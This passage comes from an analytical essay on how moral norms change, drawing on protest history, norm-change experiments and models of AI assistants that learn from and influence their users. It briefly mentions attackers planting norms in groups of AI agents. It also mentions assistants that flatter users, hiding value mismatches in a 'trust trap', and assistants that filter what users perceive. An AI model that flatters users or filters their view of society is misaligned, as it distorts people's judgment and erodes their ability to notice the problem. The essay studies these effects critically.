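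Enslaved people had no lawful way to object to slavery. At the end of 1831, up to 60,000 of them rose up in Jamaica, in a revolt that began as a strike for wages. The colonial authorities executed more than 300. Parliament passed an act to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, and many historians think the revolt hastened it.

In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues from this history that moral argument alone seldom persuades people who hold power over others, because their power biases their reasoning. She says contention can overcome this bias by forcing them to respond to the people they have ignored. Contention ranges from petitions and boycotts to strikes and revolts, so her argument supports disruption more than lawbreaking as such. If she is right, a record made by the powerful will be least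 reliable when they are being challenged.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell (2018) put more weight on living conditions. They argue that people extend moral concern to outsiders more readily when they feel safe from violence, disease and scarcity, and withdraw it when they feel threatened. A campaign that would fail in a frightened society may succeed in a secure one. On this theory, protest is at most part of the explanation for a reform, and prosperity and working institutions may matter as much.

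Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023) gives a longer list of causes, which includes new moral insights, scientific discoveries, technology, the growth of societies, social movements, and experiments in living, in which people try out new arrangements and show that the old rules were unnecessary. He argues that together these causes push societies towards moral improvement, though with setbacks and no guarantee, and that institutions then preserve the gains. If so, an enforcement-based learner that misjudged protesters would leave some other routes to reform open, but it would also mark down the many experiments in living that begin as violations of a norm in force.

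The Freedom Rides show how closely the causes can depend on one another. Court rulings against segregated travel had achieved little in the Deep South before the riders tested them. The riders could appeal to these rulings, which lawyers had won through ordinary litigation. In September 1961 the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, issued rules that put the rulings into practice. It makes no sense to assign the courts, the riders and the regulator each a percentage of the credit.

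The political scientist Omar Wasow (2020) measured the effect of protest more directly in *Agenda Seeding*, a study of black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, Democratic presidential candidates later won about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more of the vote. Violent protests had the opposite effect. Wasow estimated it using rainfall after King's assassination in April 1968, since rain kept people off the streets in some places but not others. He concluded that the violence moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election.

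The estimate for nonviolent protest is less reliable than the one for violence because protesters chose where to march and may have chosen places that were already changing. The rainfall method avoids this problem but assumes that rain affected votes only through the protests. With these caveats, the results suggest that the majorities who told Gallup that demonstrations hurt the cause were right that riots did but wrong that peaceful protests did.

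Wasow also found that nonviolent protest had the most influence on news coverage and opinion when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. In March 1965, state troopers beat peaceful marchers in Selma, Alabama, in front of television cameras. In a Harris poll two months later, 48% of Americans sided with the civil-rights groups and 21% with the state (Roper Center records). Many viewers evidently took the beatings as evidence against the troopers, whereas a machine that simply learned norms from punishment would have counted them against the marchers.

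## Whether norms upheld by punishment can still change

Birmingham's police enforced segregation for decades, and the city still gave it up, so punishment alone does not make a norm permanent. But a norm can last long after it stops being useful, and machines that learn norms from punishment and then help enforce them might make it last even longer. How much longer depends on how norms that people enforce against one another end.

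### The lone reformer

*Normative Conflict and Normative Change* (Noblit and Hadfield, 2023) models a group of n people who each support one of two public goods, as villagers might each help maintain either a well or a road. In each round, a person who contributes to good 1 loses c₁, and every member, including her, receives b₁/n. Good 2 works the same way, with c₂ and b₂. Everyone also punishes anyone who supports the other good. Each punishment reduces the target's payoff by p and the punisher's by k. In the first version of the model, nobody gives in to punishment, but behaviors with higher payoffs become more common in the wider population.

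Suppose everyone supports good 1 except one reformer, who supports good 2. The other n − 1 members all punish her, and she punishes all of them. Her behaviour can spread only if

(c₁ − b₁/n) − (c₂ − b₂/n) > (n − 1)(p + k)

The left side is what she saves by supporting good 2, after counting her own share of what her contribution produces. The right side is what she loses by fighting the whole group, which is 19 × 2 = 38 when n = 20 and p = k = 1.

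The condition does not include the new norm's benefit to the other members. Suppose both goods cost 5 to support, b₁ is 10 and b₂ is 100. If everyone switched, each member would be 90 points better off in every round. But the reformer's share of the benefit from her own contribution rises only from 0.5 to 5, a gain of 4.5, and she needs a gain of more than 38 to be better off. With equal costs, b₂ would have to exceed b₁ by more than 760 to give her that.

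She loses some of her points by punishing the majority. A reformer who punished nobody would lose only the 19 points from being punished, which is still far more than 4.5.

### How a better norm can win

Noblit and Hadfield then let people give in to punishment. A "Fair-Weather Friend" supports good 1 until a supporter of good 2 punishes him, then switches to good 2 and punishes supporters of good 1. Switching ends his conflict with the reformer but begins one with the other n − 2 members. If he privately values the two goods equally, he does better by switching only if conflict with the reformer lowers his payoff more than conflict with all those members combined. With the numbers above, the 18 members lower it by 2 each, or 36 in total, so the reformer must lower it by more than eighteen times as much as an ordinary member does.

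The rule-breaker must also gain this power from the new behaviour itself, not from organising other people. Noblit and Hadfield give the example of a patriarchal society that keeps women out of public places. The rule also denies women the skills and resources they would need to punish anyone, so a woman who breaks it may become harder to punish and better able to punish others.

When this condition holds, the benefit to the group finally counts. The reformer fights everyone for one round, the others switch, and she enjoys the better norm for as long as the group lasts. If the group survives from each round to the next with probability ω, the new norm spreads when

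her private saving + [ω/(1 − ω)] × [(b₂ − c₂) − (b₁ − c₁)] > (n − 1)(p + k)

With ω = 0.9 she can expect nine more rounds, so even if she saves nothing privately, an improvement of just over 4.2 points a round for each member is enough to make up for the 38 points. With ω = 0.5 she can expect only one more round, so the improvement has to be more than 38 points.

Once the new norm is established, its benefit to the group stops mattering again. Anyone who went back to good 1 would lose more than 36 points against each of nineteen opponents, so he would need a private saving of more than 684 points to gain from switching.

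Noblit and Hadfield call their conditions highly restrictive, and few real norms can meet them. The model is better at explaining why isolated dissenters fail than how organised ones succeed, because it leaves out much of what reform movements do. It excludes coordinated punishment, which Noblit and Hadfield expect would make change easier. The Birmingham campaign's boycott of downtown shops was a punishment of this kind. The model also has no courts or legislatures, and it assumes that a norm affects everyone alike, which was not true of segregation. Where a norm helps some people and hurts others, Noblit and Hadfield expect conflict to produce norms that favour one side.

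### Groups that punish for a bad norm

People will also enforce a norm that harms their group without being told to. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) had 232 students in Melbourne play a contribution game in groups of four for 20 rounds. In the harmful version, each token a player contributed returned 0.2 tokens to every member, only 0.8 in total, so everyone would have been better off if nobody had contributed.

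Players contributed an average of 0.7 tokens a round when they could not punish one another and 3.4 when they could. High contributors did most of the punishing, and low contributors received most of it. Excluding the cost of punishment, each player lost about 11 tokens over the game through the extra contributions. The loss was small compared with the 30 tokens each player received every round, but the rule that caused it served no purpose.

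A second experiment comes close to testing whether people learn norms from punishment. Thirty people read the record of a harmful game with punishment and then rated how appropriate it would be to contribute nothing in the last round. The more punishment they had seen, the less appropriate they rated it, with a rank correlation of −0.67. They earned money for picking the most common answer, so their ratings reflect what they thought the group's norm was, which may differ from their own opinion. The records also differed in other ways, such as how much the players contributed, so punishment may not explain the whole correlation.

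Norms can also outlast the danger that produced them. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* describes a 30-day game in which players risked a collective loss. A higher risk led to stronger norms of co-operation, which held up better when the risk changed.

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) tested when a group will abandon a norm that no longer suits its members. The experiment put 1,020 people into 54 groups, nearly all of 20. In each round, the members met in random pairs and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Then, one by one, members began to earn more from green, until all of them did. If two paired members chose different colours, each paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour, so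 the first to switch to green paid the most.

In their model, change becomes self-sustaining once the share of people who have switched reaches

threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

where b is the extra reward for choosing the colour one prefers and p is now the largest possible penalty. If b is 40% of p, the threshold is 30%. If b is only 14% of p, it is 43%. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups with a threshold below about 35% would switch to green, and that groups above it would stay with blue in what they call a conformity trap. The model correctly predicted the outcome in 96% of the groups. When the members could choose the penalties themselves, they set them too high and kept the bad norm. Groups found it easier to abandon the norm when they had a shared understanding of what they would gain.

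The formula also shows how a machine that punishes could block a reform. A group with a threshold of 30% should manage to change. But if machines that enforce the old norm double the penalty, b falls from 40% of p to 20%, and the threshold rises to 40%. The group is now in the trap, although its members want the change as much as before.

### Committed minorities

A small group of reformers who refuse to conform can sometimes change what everyone else does. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, studied this with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people instructed to use the same alternative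 name every time.

The attempt failed in the five groups where these committed members made up less than a quarter of the total. On average, only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where committed members made up between 25% and 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others were using it by the end. Two of the groups differed by a single committed member, and the attempt succeeded only in the group with the extra member.

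A minority of a quarter can be enough to change a norm because people judge what is normal from a small sample. In the model that Centola and colleagues used, each person picks the name that would have done best against her recent partners, and a memory of about twelve rounds fitted the participants' behaviour well. She switches if at least seven of her last twelve partners used the new name. The chance of that is about 1.4% if a quarter of her partners use it, but only 0.07% if 15% do. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch, so a large enough minority starts a chain reaction.

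Shorter memories make this easier. When a quarter of the group uses the new name, someone who remembers only four rounds has about a 5% chance of having met it at least three times in those rounds. So a learner with a short memory helps to start a reform if it takes part in the group, and it also catches up with reforms quickly, as the earlier lag calculation showed.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language models. The models played in random pairs and chose between the letters Q and M, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each model's memory covered its last five rounds, or three for Llama 3. Individual models with no history had no detectable preference between the letters, but groups favoured M. All 40 groups of Llama 3 and all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 settled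 on it.

This hidden preference strongly affected how many committed members it took to overturn a convention:

| Model | Group size | Needed to replace M with Q | Needed to replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without outside pressure, while groups of Llama 2 gave up M only when two-thirds of the members were committed to Q. A group of machines can therefore resist one change and accept another for reasons unrelated to the merits of either, and a developer who tested the machines one at a time would not discover this. These models are old, and newer ones may have different thresholds.

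Both experiments make change look easier than it was in Birmingham. A name for a face and a letter of the alphabet have no moral stakes, and nobody loses status or property when the convention changes. The experiments also involved little punishment. A mismatch automatically penalized both partners equally, and no player could choose to hurt a dissenter, as Birmingham's police could. Centola and colleagues say that the 25% figure is not universal and that emotional attachment to a norm may make people resist change more.

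A critical mass can also form around a bad cause. Centola and colleagues mention people whom the Chinese government pays to steer conversations on social media, and Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could use tipping points to plant norms in groups of AI agents. A shorter memory makes a learner more responsive to someone like King, but also to a segregationist like Kasper.

### Assistants that learn their users' values

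Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind modelled what happens when a machine influences the people it learns from. Their July paper, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describes a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The model represents a user's values as a list of numbers, V, and the assistant's picture of those values as a second list, M. A third list, E, represents the values that would serve the user best in current social conditions, and it changes over time.

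At each step the assistant updates its picture:

new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

Here λ is the assistant's learning rate. At 0.1, the assistant closes a tenth of the gap between its picture and the user's present values. The user's values move too:

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + social influence + random exploration

The constant w sets how fast the user learns from experience. Social influence pulls her towards the average of her neighbours. The constant α measures how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her. The researchers call this "alignment strength", and concede that this is not the phrase's usual meaning. Since the assistant's picture reflects her past, a high α pulls her back towards that past.

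If E moves at a steady speed, the user ends up following it at a fixed distance. Rearranging the researchers' formula gives the number of steps by which she is late:

steps behind = (1 + α/λ) / w

With w at its default value of 0.05, this gives:

| Alignment strength α | Learning rate λ | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no influence) | any | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

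The harm an assistant does depends only on the ratio of α to λ, so an influential assistant does no more harm than a weak one if it learns proportionately faster.

Users would find the problem hard to notice. The assistant's estimate of a user's values is 1/λ steps away from her actual values, whatever α is, so an assistant that holds her far back seems to match her as well as one that barely affects her. In the model, people rely more on an assistant the better it matches them, so they keep using it while both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. An assistant that flatters its user makes the trap harder to escape because it hides even the mismatch that exists.

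In simulations with sudden changes, users took longer to recover when α was higher, and recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In one run, conditions changed drastically at step 30. Users with α at 0.1 soon adapted, but those with α at 0.5 were still poorly adapted and relying heavily on their assistants when the run ended at step 150.

What Tomašev and colleagues call value lock-in is closer to a long delay. Their stability proof implies that users always catch up eventually after a single change, provided that λ and w are above zero. In the equations with default λ and w, the average user still has about 37% of the gap to close 120 steps after the change if α is 0.5, compared with 6% if α is 0.1. After 500 steps, only about 2% remains even when α is 0.5.

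The delay becomes permanent if the assistant stops learning. If λ is set to zero after the assistant has learned the old values, with α at 0.1 and w at 0.05, the user's values move a third of the way to the new ones and stay there. The frozen classifier that Vinitsky and colleagues used has likewise stopped learning. Tomašev and colleagues consider a milder case, in which developers pull every assistant towards one fixed set of values. The assistants keep learning, but their users' values still settle between the developers' values and the ones that would suit the users best.

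Institutions can add to the delay. In an extension of the model, E drifts towards the average user's values, as it might if legislators followed public opinion. If institutions respond to users as quickly as users learn from experience, society changes at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce, even when assistants have no influence. The fraction falls to a third when α equals λ and to a seventh when α is five times λ, but change does not stop.

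Their remedy is adaptive alignment, which reduces the assistant's influence when its user falls far behind E and restores it once she catches up. In a simulated shock, this let users adapt who had been stuck when α was held at 0.8. But if the assistant still learned slowly, what it had learned stayed close to the old values, and it pulled the user back towards them when its influence returned. Also raising λ during the change, so that the assistant learned faster, largely solved this.

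A real assistant could not apply the remedy directly because nobody can measure E, and Tomašev and colleagues say that designers would have to approximate it with other signals. The model also assumes that keeping up with E is good for people, so a society could score well in it without making any moral progress. The researchers acknowledge that the model cannot distinguish a beneficial change from a harmful one, such as the erosion of human-rights protections, and that in the harmful case an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect them.

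### From values to sanctions

These assistants learn what their users value, whereas an enforcement-based learner learns what people punish. The equations can still describe such a learner if V stands for how strongly people punish an act, M for the learner's estimate of V, and E for how strongly people would punish the act if their habits already matched their reasons. Then α is the influence of the learner's verdicts on the people who punish. A learner that files reports nobody acts on has an α of zero. A system that screens parade applications for the police has a high α, and it has to update quickly to avoid holding back reform.

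Fast updating is harder with sanctions than with values. The assistant in the model observes its user at every step, but an enforcement-based learner may get no new records when deterrence keeps people from breaking a norm. Until new records arrive, λ is effectively zero, however high the designer set it.

The value model probably also understates what influence can do. Its users move a fixed fraction of the way towards their neighbours, so a minority's effect grows smoothly with its size, without the tipping point found in the groups that Andreoni and colleagues studied. Near a tipping point, a modest extra penalty can determine whether a reform happens, not just when.

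Machines can also keep an old convention in place without punishing anyone, if there are enough of them. If more than half of a group were machines that had stopped learning, a person who did what most of her partners did would usually keep the old convention even after every other human had dropped it.

Whether people can see dissent matters as much as how fast anyone learns from it. Tomašev and colleagues tested an assistant that filters what its user perceives. A share φ of her picture of society comes from the assistant's stale model, and the rest comes from direct experience. With the default settings, she is 40 steps behind when φ is zero. By their equations, she is 90 steps behind when φ is 0.5 and 490 when it is 0.9. The lag grows this much because filtering both strengthens the assistant's pull and weakens the user's own learning.

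A filter would also have changed the results of the naming experiment, where the committed members met a new partner in every round and nobody could hide those meetings. If a moderation system had hidden half of them, a committed quarter of the group would have made up only about 14% of the partners that everyone else saw. In the experiment, even a minority of 21% failed to change the norm.
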